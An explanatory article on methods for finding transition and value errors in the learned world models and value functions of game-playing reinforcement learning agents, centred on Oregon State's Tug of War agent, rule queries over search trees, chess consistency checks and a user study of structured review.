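# Finding errors in the learned world models and value functions of reinforcement learning agents

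## What these agents learn, and what counts as an error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number that scores what happened. Training adjusts the agent to make high scores more likely. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go, StarCraft and Atari video games and to control robots. Besides a rule for picking actions, many of these agents learn a model that predicts what an action will lead to and an estimate of how good a situation is. Both usually contain mistakes after training, but the agent may still win most of its games. People who want to rely on such an agent or improve it therefore need ways other than the final score to find these mistakes.

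### States, rewards and values

A state $s$ is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In chess that is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few details such as who may still castle. An action $a$ is one of the choices open to the agent in that state. After each action the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward $r$, a single number; in a board game the reward is typically 0 until the last move and then depends on who won. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions, either one fixed action per state or a probability for each. (Often the agent receives only part of the state, such as the current image on a game screen. The literature calls that an observation, and is not always careful to keep the two words apart.)

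Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from a given point on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$ to the return, and the same reward after 17 steps adds 0.84. The quicker route therefore has a slightly higher return. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. For a game with a definite end, designers can set $\gamma$ to 1. If the reward is then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, each game's return is 1 or 0, and the average return is the probability of winning.

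The value of a state is the return that one should expect from it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of an online course by the AI company, defines it as the expected return for an agent that starts in the state and follows a particular policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

A related quantity, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. The agent has no access to either quantity, so it relies on a learned estimate called a value function, usually a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a number.

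A state's true value depends on the policy the agent follows. A chess position that a grandmaster would win may have a true value of 0.4 for an agent whose policy misses the winning plan, and an estimate of 0.4 is then correct. The return is recursive, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so true values at successive steps must satisfy the same relation in expectation. The Bellman error is the amount by which an agent's estimates violate it.

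A dynamics model, or world model, predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Many agents have no such model and choose actions directly from the policy or from Q. Others use a model supplied by their programmers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, plans with the actual rules of the game. Its successor MuZero learns a model from experience and predicts latent states, which are vectors that a person can't interpret directly. Some agents use the model only during training, to generate imagined experience for the policy to learn from, so the policy can pick up the model's mistakes. Mistakes are easiest to trace in agents that use the model when choosing an action.

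### How a planning agent combines the parts

Before it acts, a planning agent predicts the state that each available action leads to, then does the same from each predicted state. This produces a search tree, a branching set of possible futures with the current state at its root. No agent can follow every branch to the end of a long game. With 20 actions per state, looking ahead ten steps already produces about ten trillion branches. The agent therefore stops the search partway and uses its value function to score the states at the tips of the tree (the leaves). It passes those scores back up to the root and takes the action with the best result. After the real environment changes state, the agent usually builds a new tree.

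Minimax is the classic way to pass values up the search tree in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A state where the agent moves takes the highest of the values below it. A state where the opponent moves takes the lowest, because minimax assumes the opponent picks whatever is worst for the agent. Suppose the opponent has two replies to each action, leading to leaves worth 0.70 and 0.40 if the agent attacks, and 0.60 and 0.55 if it defends. Attacking is then worth 0.40 and defending 0.55, so the agent defends. Each action's value depends only on its lowest leaf, so if the value function wrongly scores the 0.70 leaf at 0.95, the result doesn't change. But if it wrongly scores the 0.40 leaf at 0.65, the value of attacking rises to 0.65 and the agent attacks. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) examines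 an agent of this type, which plays a strategy game with a learned dynamics model and a learned value function.

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly, one simulated line of play at a time. Each simulation starts at the root and, at every state that it has met before, goes on with the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of that action so far, the $N$ terms count visits to the state and to the action, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions with few visits. On reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the value function scores it, and the score travels back along the path and updates each average on the way. An action with an average of 0.60 after four visits drops to 0.55 if the fifth simulation returns 0.35. When the simulations run out, the agent plays the action with the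 highest average, or picks among actions according to their visit counts. AlphaZero and MuZero replace the square-root term with one that a learned policy weights, which concentrates the search on moves that the policy already rates as likely. Averaging means that a single bad leaf estimate does less damage than under minimax. The price is that the search hardly looks at branches to which the policy gives a low probability.

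### Coding bugs, transition errors, value errors and bad decisions

Such an agent makes a bad decision when it chooses an action whose true value is lower than that of the best action available. Bad decisions result from one or more of three kinds of error. A coding bug is a mistake in the program that people wrote around the networks. A transition error occurs when the dynamics model predicts the wrong consequence of an action. A value error is a gap between the estimated value and the true expected return under the same policy, and it can occur even when the dynamics model's predictions are correct.

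The causes of an error are not always easy to tell apart. Lam and colleagues found a tree in which the model predicted that one of the agent's bases would have roughly zero health, which ends the game. The model then predicted another turn anyway, and the value function gave that impossible state a non-zero probability of winning. Passing that probability back to the root made a losing line of play look better than it was. Lam and colleagues classify this as a value function error, but note that one could also blame the procedure that builds the tree, which should have treated the health as zero and stopped. The cause matters because more training is an indirect way to fix a missing check for the end of the game.

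Transition errors typically occur in states that the agent's recorded experience doesn't cover. A dynamics model learns from that experience, but a planner can also use it to predict what happens in other states. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that these predictions can be unreliable, and that a policy trained on them can learn the wrong thing. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues infer in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that large value errors are more likely on actions the policy rarely takes. They took trained MuZero agents and replaced the learned dynamics model with the real simulator, which removed transition errors. They also replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy favours it. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, each state offers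 five actions, so five steps of search try each action once, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. That agent did much worse than one that followed its policy without searching. The value function was the only learned part still in use, so its errors must have caused the drop.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) applies software engineering's distinction between failures and faults to agents. A failure is "external, incorrect behavior with respect to the requirements", a definition taken from the software-testing literature. For a game-playing agent, the paper counts any decision that falls short of a knowledgeable user's standards as a failure, even if the agent recovers later. A fault is the underlying cause that may lead to a failure. The paper also calls faults "bugs", so the bugs in its experiment are transition errors and value errors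 in trained networks, not coding mistakes.

Under their definition of failure, a user who is wrong about the game can call a sound move a failure. A fault may also never produce a failure.

### Why a good score can hide errors

An agent is in a state where it can take one of two actions. Action A has a true value of 0.60, say a 60% chance of winning, and action B has a true value of 0.50. The agent's estimate for A is exact. If it estimates B at 0.72, it picks B and loses 0.10 in expected value. If it estimates B at 0.58, it still picks A, so the error doesn't affect its choice.

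Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the two errors, each the estimate minus the truth. The agent picks B when

$$e_B - e_A > 0.10$$

and several things follow. The loss does not grow with the error: an estimate of 0.61 for B costs 0.10, and so does an estimate of 0.99. An error in the safe direction costs nothing however large it is, so the agent could rate B at 0.05 and still play perfectly here. Errors that the two actions share cancel out, since estimates of 0.80 and 0.70 lead to the same choice as 0.60 and 0.50. (They cancel in this state only. One move earlier, a planner that sees 0.80 where the truth is 0.60 may steer into this state and away from another that is really worth 0.70.)

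Even errors that make the agent lose games may barely change its overall score. If the state in which the agent overrates B comes up in one game out of a hundred, the mistake lowers the win rate by a tenth of a percentage point. That drop would go unnoticed in a test of 1,000 games, which has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Hamrick and colleagues kept MuZero's usual tree search but replaced the learned model with the real simulator and allowed up to 625 simulations per move. Performance across their environments rose by a median of only about 2 percentage points. The big exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator there also gave the search information that the agent normally lacks, such as when the ghosts stop being edible. The small median gain could mean that the learned models had few errors, or that they had many and the search and policy compensated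 for them, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

A silent error can still become harmful later. Whether an error matters depends on which states the agent reaches and which actions it compares, and both can change while the network stays the same. The breadth-first experiment turned silent value errors into lost games without changing any weights. A determined opponent can have a similar effect, and people have beaten superhuman Go programs with an attack that researchers had worked out beforehand.

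### What shows that an error is real

An estimate that looks odd to an expert is worth investigating, but classifying it as an error requires some form of ground truth. Research on these agents uses four kinds.

The first is a prediction that breaks a rule of the environment. In the strategy game that Lam and colleagues used, a damaged base never regains health, so a predicted rise in health is wrong regardless of the true next state. A script can check every prediction in thousands of trees for such errors. It catches only violations of rules that someone has written down, and it misses predictions that are legal but false.

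To test the value function, the experimenter puts the agent in the state, lets it play on many times under the same policy, and compares the average return with the estimate. A single game is not enough, because an agent with a true 60% chance of winning still loses four times in ten. In the example above, 100 games after action B would measure its value with a standard error of 0.05. That is enough to show that the estimate of 0.72 is wrong, but not enough to settle the case of 0.58. Detecting that smaller error with the same confidence would take around 750 games.

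A dynamics model can be tested by taking the action and comparing the predicted next state with the real one. Chance complicates this test too. The model in Lam and colleagues' agent predicts a single next state, but damage in the game is partly random, so a small mismatch on one occasion may be due only to chance. The test also requires predictions that can be compared directly with what happened, and latent states can't be compared this way.

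The remaining option is to plant an error in advance or enlarge an existing one. Khanna and colleagues wrote scripts to find predictions that were objectively wrong, checked the results by hand, and exaggerated the errors whose effects were too small to notice easily. The experimenters then know what there is to find, but they learn only how well a method does on errors of that size, which may make the method look better than it is.

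Known errors make it possible to grade a method with two numbers. Recall is the share of the known errors that it found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{known errors found}}{\text{known errors}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{reports that were real errors}}{\text{all reports}}$$

Suppose there are ten known errors and someone files twelve reports. If three of the reports each identify a different known error and the other nine are false alarms, recall is 0.30 and precision is 0.25. It is easy to raise either number if the other is allowed to fall. Flagging every node in a search tree gives perfect recall but very low precision, while filing a single correct report gives perfect precision but a recall of 0.10. The scoring counts only errors on the experimenters' list, so measured precision is too low if some of the "false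 alarms" are real errors that the experimenters missed. Recall depends on the list even more. A newly trained agent comes with no list of its errors, so recall can only be measured against errors that someone has already found or planted.

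## Reading and querying the search trees of a strategy-game agent

Lam and colleagues looked for errors in an agent that plays Tug of War, a game that their laboratory at Oregon State University built on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each of the two players has a base at one end of each lane. Before each 30-second wave, each player picks one lane and buys buildings for it. Every building produces one soldier per wave. The soldiers march down their lane without orders, fight the enemy soldiers they meet, and attack the enemy base if they reach it.

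Of the three types of soldier, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. Players can also save up for as many as three pylons, which raise their income. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 waves (20 minutes), the player with the weakest base loses.

A player makes at most 40 decisions in a game, each about what to buy and for which lane. The number of affordable purchases ranges from tens to tens of thousands. The only reward is 1 for a win, so a state's value is the probability of winning from it.

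### The agent and its tree

The agent's input is a list of named quantities, not the image on the screen. The list includes the wave number, the health of every base, the agent's own unspent money, both players' buildings and pylons, and the number of soldiers of each type in each quarter of each lane. It omits the health and exact position of individual soldiers. This input is still enough for strong play, and Lam and colleagues judged the trained agent likely better than most people with some experience of the game.

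The agent has three learned parts. A dynamics model takes a state and both players' purchases and predicts the state 30 seconds later. An action ranker orders the possible purchases by how good they look. A value function estimates the probability of winning. One network serves as both the ranker and the value function. It is a Q function that learned by playing against earlier versions of itself for two days, and the value of a state is the Q-value of its best action. A mistake in this network can therefore give a leaf the wrong score or rank a good purchase so low that the search never considers it.

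The Q function also outputs separate probabilities for winning by destroying the top base, winning by destroying the bottom base, and losing in the corresponding ways. These probabilities add up to 1, and the value is the sum of the win probabilities.

The search looks two waves ahead. At the root, it takes the agent's 20 highest-ranked purchases and the enemy's 10, and the dynamics model predicts a next state for each of the 200 pairs. From each of those states, it takes 5 purchases for the agent and 3 for the enemy, for 15 more predictions. A full tree has 3,200 predicted states, of which 3,000 are leaves. The value function scores the leaves, and minimax passes the scores back to the root.

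Nobody can follow 3,200 predictions at once, but each is a small claim about named quantities, for example that a base with 1,200 health will have 900 in half a minute if both players build in the other lane. Someone who knows the rules can look for impossible claims without knowing which purchase is best. This matters most when the agent plays better than the person examining it. That person can't fault the agent's choice of purchase but can still notice a prediction that a damaged base will heal, which the rules don't allow.

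### Thirteen lost games

Three of the system's main software developers and two designers of the agent were the first to try this. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions to find as many flaws as they could. Their interface played back a game and let them stop before any wave. It then showed the estimated win probability of each of the 20 candidate purchases and, on request, the search tree. At first the tree showed only the line of play that minimax predicted, and the team opened other branches by hand.

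Lam and colleagues had far too many trees to read. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost, reasoning that a loss probably involved some error, but with up to 40 decisions per game, that could still mean 520 trees. The trees for early decisions weren't worth reading because all the purchases had about the same estimated probability of winning. The team settled on looking for sudden drops in that probability, which suggested that the agent had just made a mistake, and for large differences among the estimates for the candidate purchases. They also mention a formula from other researchers that could automate part of the choice. It subtracts the average Q value in a state from the highest, so it picks out states where a random action would, on average, be much worse than the best one.

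All these signs come from the agent's own value estimates, which may themselves be wrong. If the value function overrates a losing position for ten waves, the estimate drops only when the loss becomes obvious, so the decision just before the drop may not be the one that lost the game. An error that inflates the estimates for all 20 purchases equally also produces no visible differences between them.

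Still, the team found several errors. In one tree, the dynamics model predicted that the agent's bottom base would be almost destroyed at wave 39 and then have more health at wave 40, which the game's rules forbid. In another, the model predicted two enemy Immortals in the bottom lane when the enemy owned no building that could produce them. The agent rarely used Immortals there, and the team suspected that the model had too few training examples to learn which building produces them.

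The team found another error by comparing two branches in which both players built only in the top lane. Purchases in one lane don't affect the other, so the model should have predicted the same bottom lane in both branches, but it predicted different numbers of Marines there. The model is deterministic, so chance can't explain the difference. At least one prediction must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

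These three are transition errors. Lam and colleagues attribute two others to the value function. In one, it predicted a non-zero chance of winning after the agent's base had been destroyed. In the other, it made opposite forecasts for two nearly identical leaves reached by nearly identical purchases. The agent would probably win by destroying the top base in one leaf and the bottom base in the other.

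The evidence for that last error is weaker than for the others. Under the game's rules, two similar states can have different futures, since a small difference in army size can decide a battle. The error also may not have affected the agent's decisions, because minimax uses the total probability of winning, which can stay the same when the forecast shifts from one enemy base to the other.

Most of the errors were easy to describe in general terms, so the team could search for more of them automatically. Their script searched every tree from six lost games for predictions that base health would rise. In four of the games, it found such a prediction at the decision point just before the final moments. Some of the predicted rises were larger than 10%, enough to mislead the agent in a close game.

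The four cases don't show that the error caused the losses. A player usually loses because a base runs out of health, so lost games tend to end in low-health states. The team thought the dynamics model had been trained on few such states because the agent usually won. An error that occurs mainly at low health will appear near the end of lost games even if it never changes a purchase. Running the script on games that the agent won narrowly would have been a useful comparison.

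### Rules as database queries

A year later the group turned the script into a general tool. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts CheckList, a method for testing language-processing software. In CheckList, people write templates that generate thousands of test sentences. In the adapted version, CheckList for RL, a person writes a condition that the agent's predictions should rarely or never meet. The tool stores every tree from a game in a database, with tables for states, actions and win probabilities, and returns all records that match the condition. It then plots the matches per decision and highlights them in the tree.

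The rules fall into three classes. A static rule concerns a single predicted state. For example, a lane can't contain Immortals if their owner has no Immortal buildings there. A transition rule, such as the rule that health never rises, compares a state with the one predicted to follow it. A symmetry rule compares predictions for two situations that the game treats alike. For example, swapping the top and bottom lanes in the input should swap them in the prediction, and the same goes for the two players. To test a symmetry rule, the tool creates the swapped situations, which never occurred in the recorded game, and runs the agent's networks on them.

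The query for a rise in the health of the enemy's top base reads:

`outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0`

The input state is the one before the predicted wave, and the output state is the one after it. The query excludes rises in health of up to 0.25% of a base's starting 2,000, because they might only be imprecision in the network's output.

The developers tried the tool on one lost game by an agent that won 80 to 90% of its games against various opponents without search. The game had 29 decision points, and its trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions.

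| Impossible prediction | Matches | Where in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's top base gains more than 5 health | 26,540 | almost every decision after the first two |
| Agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 | 5 decisions |
| Immortals present without a building for them | 663 | 3 decisions, 611 of them at the last |
| Banelings present without a building for them | 2 | the second decision |
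| Enemy's bottom base loses health with no agent buildings to attack it | 6,311 | the first 5 decisions |

The model thus broke the first rule in about a quarter of all its predictions. (The published totals don't quite fit together. The largest tree reportedly had 1,227 transitions and 3,680 states, but 29 trees of that size would hold only 35,583 transitions.) Reading 13 games by hand had turned up examples of such errors but had not shown how common they were.

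Missing buildings were a problem for Immortals but hardly at all for Banelings, which are cheaper and which players buy more often. This difference in the counts supports the developers' guess that the model had too little experience with Immortals, but they didn't test the guess by retraining the model on more Immortals and counting again.

These counts are a poor basis for ranking the errors. The query for phantom damage, in the last row, has no tolerance, so it counts a drop of one health point the same as a drop of 500. The first query uses a threshold of 5, and lowering it could only raise the count. The matches are also not independent. If the model makes the same mistake about a base wherever it appears, that one fault can produce matches throughout a tree.

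### What seven students wrote

Those developers had built the agent and already knew some of its weaknesses. To see whether other people could write useful rules, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the tool. Each two-hour session began with a 30-minute tutorial, and the students could consult a sheet of example rules while writing their own.

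They wrote 126 rules, which the researchers sorted by hand. Ninety-eight were sound, meaning they follow from the rules of the game, so any violation is a real error. Twelve were suspicions, which usually hold, so a violation is only a reason to look more closely. For example, one student proposed that if the agent has Banelings and the enemy has bought no Immortal buildings, the enemy's base should lose health. The remaining 16 were unsound because they rested on a misunderstanding of the game.

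Although 78% of the rules were sound, the share of matches that were real errors could be different, because one unsound rule could match thousands of correct predictions while a sound one might match nothing. The study measured whether people could write rules, and the students did well. About two thirds of the 110 usable rules were original, neither copied from the examples nor based on flaws that the students had seen in sample trees. Some took forms that the researchers hadn't thought of. Recall remained unknown, whereas Khanna and colleagues were able to measure it in their experiment with 65 people.

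The students' rules also show what this kind of testing tends to miss. The largest group, 61 rules, covered cause and effect, such as soldiers appearing without buildings. Another 22 were symmetry rules, 20 required a number to stay within a range, and 7 required a quantity to only rise or only fall. Of the cause-and-effect rules, 26 dealt with wins and losses that the agent shouldn't have forecast. For example, if the agent's top base has no health left, its chance of winning in that lane must be zero.

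Rules like that test the value function mostly in games that are already over. It's much harder to write one for an ordinary position at wave 15, because you can't tell from the rules of Tug of War whether the agent's chance of winning there is 0.55 or 0.75. Eight of the symmetry rules did apply to win probabilities in the middle of a game, but a value function that overrates every aggressive build by 0.20, in both lanes and for both players, would pass them all. Finding that error would require comparing the function's predictions with measured returns.

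Students also differed in how widely they searched. One wrote 41 usable rules, many of which checked upper and lower limits on a few quantities. Another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the researchers' 15 subcategories. Software could handle some of the repetition, because a rule about the top lane nearly always has a counterpart for the bottom lane.

The query language was a limitation too. One student described in English a rule that swapped the players and the lanes at once, which the tool couldn't express. Language models might help. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer plain-language questions about recorded search trees. When a question concerned a branch that the search had barely explored, their system could run more simulations there before answering. Earlier tools translated each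 question into formal logic, and experts had to revise the translation rules for every new task.

Lu and colleagues tried 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model identified the action each question was about in 15 cases, and 15 of the answers contained all the key evidence the researchers checked for. These answers explain a choice using the tree's own statistics, so they repeat any errors in its value estimates.

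### Symmetry rules in chess

CheckList for RL reports no counts for symmetry rules in its lost game, but researchers have tested such rules on a much larger scale in chess. This approach, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, is useful when nobody knows the correct output for any one input but people know how the outputs for two inputs must be related.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They took 400,000 positions from a database of real games and swapped the two sides in each, so that each color had the other's setup. This shouldn't change the rating for the player to move, but the two ratings differed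 by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of positions and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%.

Other rules produced more violations. A position without pawns or castling rights keeps the same value when the board is rotated or reflected. In 200,000 artificial positions of this type, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Such positions are rare in master games. Each difference is also the largest across seven rotations and reflections, so the percentages are higher than a single comparison would give. Fluri and colleagues also compared ratings before and after forced moves. Playing the only legal move can't change who should win, but the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of positions.

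We can't tell from these tests which of the two ratings is wrong, but we can measure the size of each discrepancy. The rotation rule fails about 200 times as often at a threshold of 0.05 as at 0.5, a difference that can't be seen in a single count of violations like those in the Tug of War table.

Using eight times as many search steps reduced the inconsistencies by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but didn't eliminate them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar study of Stockfish, another leading chess program, in which every symmetry rule failed on some of more than 40,000 positions. Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper search and on positions from real games. Search therefore corrects some errors in a value function before they affect the final rating. In Tug of War, the search has less opportunity to do this because it looks only two waves ahead.

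### Whether a broken rule changes a decision

A broken rule proves that the model made an error, but not that the error changed the agent's choice. In a full Tug of War tree, each of the 20 purchases at the root takes its value from one of the 150 leaves below it. The developers found predictions of rising enemy health at almost every decision of a game played by an agent that usually wins, so most of those violations were probably harmless.

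A simple, direct test would be to cap each predicted health value at its previous level, rerun the search, and count how often the agent picks a different purchase. Both purchases would then have to be played out to learn whether the new one is better.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for agents without a search tree. The method observes an agent and extracts rules that describe its behaviour. For example, a Pac-Man agent may have learned to go north when the nearest pellet is to the north and no wall is in the way. The method uses symmetry to derive matching rules for other directions, forces the agent to follow them, and measures the reward. If the reward goes up, the agent had failed to apply a behaviour it had learned in one direction to another, and this was lowering its reward.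 Tappler and colleagues report finding weaknesses this way in six versions of Pac-Man and five driving tasks. Because the method evaluates actions, it can't show whether a bad action came from a wrong value or from something else.

The opposite problem is a model that passes its checks but still loses games. The clearest example comes from dynamics models that are fully readable because a language model writes them as ordinary program code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five games played at random. Gemini wrote a program to predict the result of each move, and the researchers tested it on every recorded move. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and tried again. This produced accurate programs for all five games in which the players can see the whole game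 state. The main failure was the card game gin rummy, where the program still got more than a fifth of new transitions wrong after 500 calls to Gemini.

These tests compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can expose mistakes that no one wrote a rule about. *Tycho* (2026), for example, is a system that writes such programs for the interactive puzzles of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In one puzzle, the program predicted that an enemy would keep to its patrol route. The next screen contradicted the prediction and pointed to a missing rule about combat. After a local repair, the system could plan with the corrected program.

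But a record can only contradict predictions about things that happened in it. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a case around this gap. He took a small chess-like game and added a rule: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of the games between competent ones. If the test records come from $N$ random games, the chance that none of them shows the rule at work is

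$$(1 - 0.0253)^N$$

which is about 36% for 40 games and 0.6% for 200. When the records miss the rule, a program without it passes every test.

Aguilar Martín then measured how much leaving out the extra rule hurt an agent's play. An agent that planned without the rule scored 0.404 against an opponent that had it, counting a draw as half a win. Two agents that both had the rule played about evenly, at 0.495. Yet the program without the rule was right about more than 98% of the states that its search visited. Programs that a language model wrote from the incomplete rules did at least as badly. Nine of 20 passed the tests, all in cases where the records happened not to show the rule, and those nine lost an average of 0.154 in score.

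He designed the game to produce this failure, and found no such gap in three other games where the language model had the full rules, so we can't infer from the experiment how common the problem is. It does show that an error rate below 2% can be enough to lose games. The Tug of War agent, by contrast, usually won even though its model broke one rule in a quarter of its predictions.

### Rules from data, and checks on latent states

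Writing rules by hand requires someone to think of them. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, instead recover equations that always hold, such as the conservation of energy, from records of a physical system's motion. They planted 15 faults, such as a mass of 1.3 where it should have been 1.0, in simulators of a double pendulum and a robot arm. They located all 15 by checking which equations failed, and raised no false alarms on two correct simulators. With a little noise in the measurements, they located 12. The method needs a trusted set of equations for comparison, though, and the faults were in programs with known physics, not learned networks.

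Their other experiment does concern learned dynamics models, and it gives a reason not to fix violations one rule at a time. They trained 84 networks to predict the motion of a double pendulum and penalised some of them for breaking its equations. The penalty did not keep predictions accurate for longer at any strength. Among the networks trained without it, those that broke the equations less tended to be more accurate over long rollouts (a rank correlation of 0.77), but ordinary one-step prediction error was a better guide (0.93). Penalising violations could also fail in Tug of War, because a model that always predicted unchanged health would never break the rule against rising health but would be useless for planning an attack.

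All the rules for Tug of War also depend on named quantities. Nobody can write "base health must not rise" for an agent like MuZero, whose latent states have no entry labelled health, so *Beyond Value* excludes such agents.

Some checks work on latent states if they also use known information, such as the planned actions. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, trained a small network to infer what the agent did between two successive latent states. In the models they studied, each step covers five actions, and the network recovers their sum. If this sum doesn't match the plan, the predicted states don't fit the planned actions. Penalising such plans during the search raised the success rate on one navigation task from 0.39 to 0.76. The mismatch helps the planner rank plans, but it doesn't identify which prediction was wrong or what the model got wrong about the room.

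## How many known errors people find in a search tree

Khanna and colleagues tested how many errors people miss when reading a search tree, which a count of broken rules doesn't measure. They asked 65 strategy game players to look for ten known errors in trees from the Tug of War agent. Players who followed a structured review procedure found 23% of the errors on average, compared with 8% for those who explored the trees more freely.

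### The review procedure

The procedure, After-Action Review for AI, adapts a method the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training exercises. Hospitals and fire crews have used versions of it, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies found a moderate benefit overall.

The Oregon State group turned to this method after an experiment with 124 people in which no type of explanation was clearly the best. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that they did so because people in their studies had to invent their own way of studying an unfamiliar agent, which used up energy they needed to understand it.

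The adapted review has seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the domain and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should happen. In practice, the reviewer writes down a prediction.
4. The reviewer identifies what did happen.
5. The reviewer describes why it happened, with the help of an explanation such as the search tree.
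6. The reviewer records what they learned from the decision, for example what they would change.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer draws lessons from all of them together.

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, first tried it with 11 students, one at a time, using trees printed on paper. Many thought the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive. Several also read too much into the trees. One felt certain the agent was working towards destroying a particular base, but the tree covered only the next two waves, so it couldn't show a long-term plan.

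### Ten errors and two groups

The 65 people in the later experiment had at least ten hours of experience with real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. The researchers assigned 33 of them to the review group and 32 to a comparison group by coin flip. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, everyone took part from home over Zoom. The researchers used quiz questions and a live dashboard to check that people were paying attention, as Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues (2021) describe in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans*.

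After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, participants watched a replay of a game that they knew the agent would lose. The replay stopped at decisions 8 and 15, and participants spent between 10 and 40 minutes on each, looking for problems in the agent's tree. The display showed only five of the 20 purchases that the agent had considered: the two it rated best, the median and the two it rated worst. The researchers had removed the rest so that everyone saw the same small tree at each decision. Each tree contained five of the ten errors.

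Both groups predicted the agent's next purchase, watched what it did and described it. The review group also wrote down why they thought the agent had done this and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and for each problem they answered the same kinds of questions and could add a label in their own words. The comparison group moved around the tree as they liked and gave each problem a location, a severity and a description. Since the comparison group also went through several of the seven steps, the experiment compares a more structured process with a less structured one.

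Five of the errors were transition errors, such as a damaged base that heals, and the other five were value errors. In three of the value errors, the forecast of who would win contradicted a base that the tree already showed as destroyed. In the other two, the forecast differed sharply from those for neighbouring branches with similar purchases. People could therefore spot all five value errors by looking for contradictions on the screen, without having to judge the value of an ordinary mid-game position.

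Khanna and colleagues call all ten errors naturally occurring, but they edited the display for nine of them because people in pilot sessions rarely found some of the subtler errors. In one case, the agent owned four buildings that produce Marines, and the edited tree showed 21 Marines in the lane. In another, the researchers set a base's health to zero beneath a forecast that its owner would win, so the edit helped to create the contradiction. Nobody in the comparison group found the one unedited error, a single missing Marine in a lane where neighbouring branches should have agreed. One error is too few to measure the effect of the edits, but recall on unedited errors could well be lower than the published figures.

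### Points for finding and describing

Each error was worth two points, one for marking the right place in the tree and one for a complete description. A partial description earned half a point. Two researchers scored a fifth of the reports independently, agreed on 80.6% of their codes, and then divided the rest between them.

People often reported the same error several times, so the researchers kept only the best score for each location and each description. If $S$ is a person's total after this step and $n$ is the number of reports they filed, then

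$$\text{recall} = \frac{S}{20} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{S}{2n}$$

Someone who files 13 reports, locates and fully describes two errors, and locates a third without describing it has $S = 5$. Their recall is 0.25 and their precision is 0.19, close to the averages in the review group.

| Average per person | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten errors | 0.233 | 0.080 |
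| Recall, transition errors | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, value errors | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision, all ten errors | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Precision, transition errors | 0.122 | 0.078 |
| Precision, value errors | 0.100 | 0.068 |

Reviewers earned credit worth 2.3 errors on average, compared with less than one in the comparison group. The difference in recall is statistically significant overall and for both types of error. The difference in precision is only just significant overall (p = 0.046) and is not significant for either type.

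The split by type is also in doubt because two labels in the published list look swapped. The list labels an Immortal that appears without a building as a value error, and a forecast of victory after the agent's base has fallen as a transition error. If the analysis used these labels as printed, it put one error of each type in the wrong group. This would not affect the overall figures.

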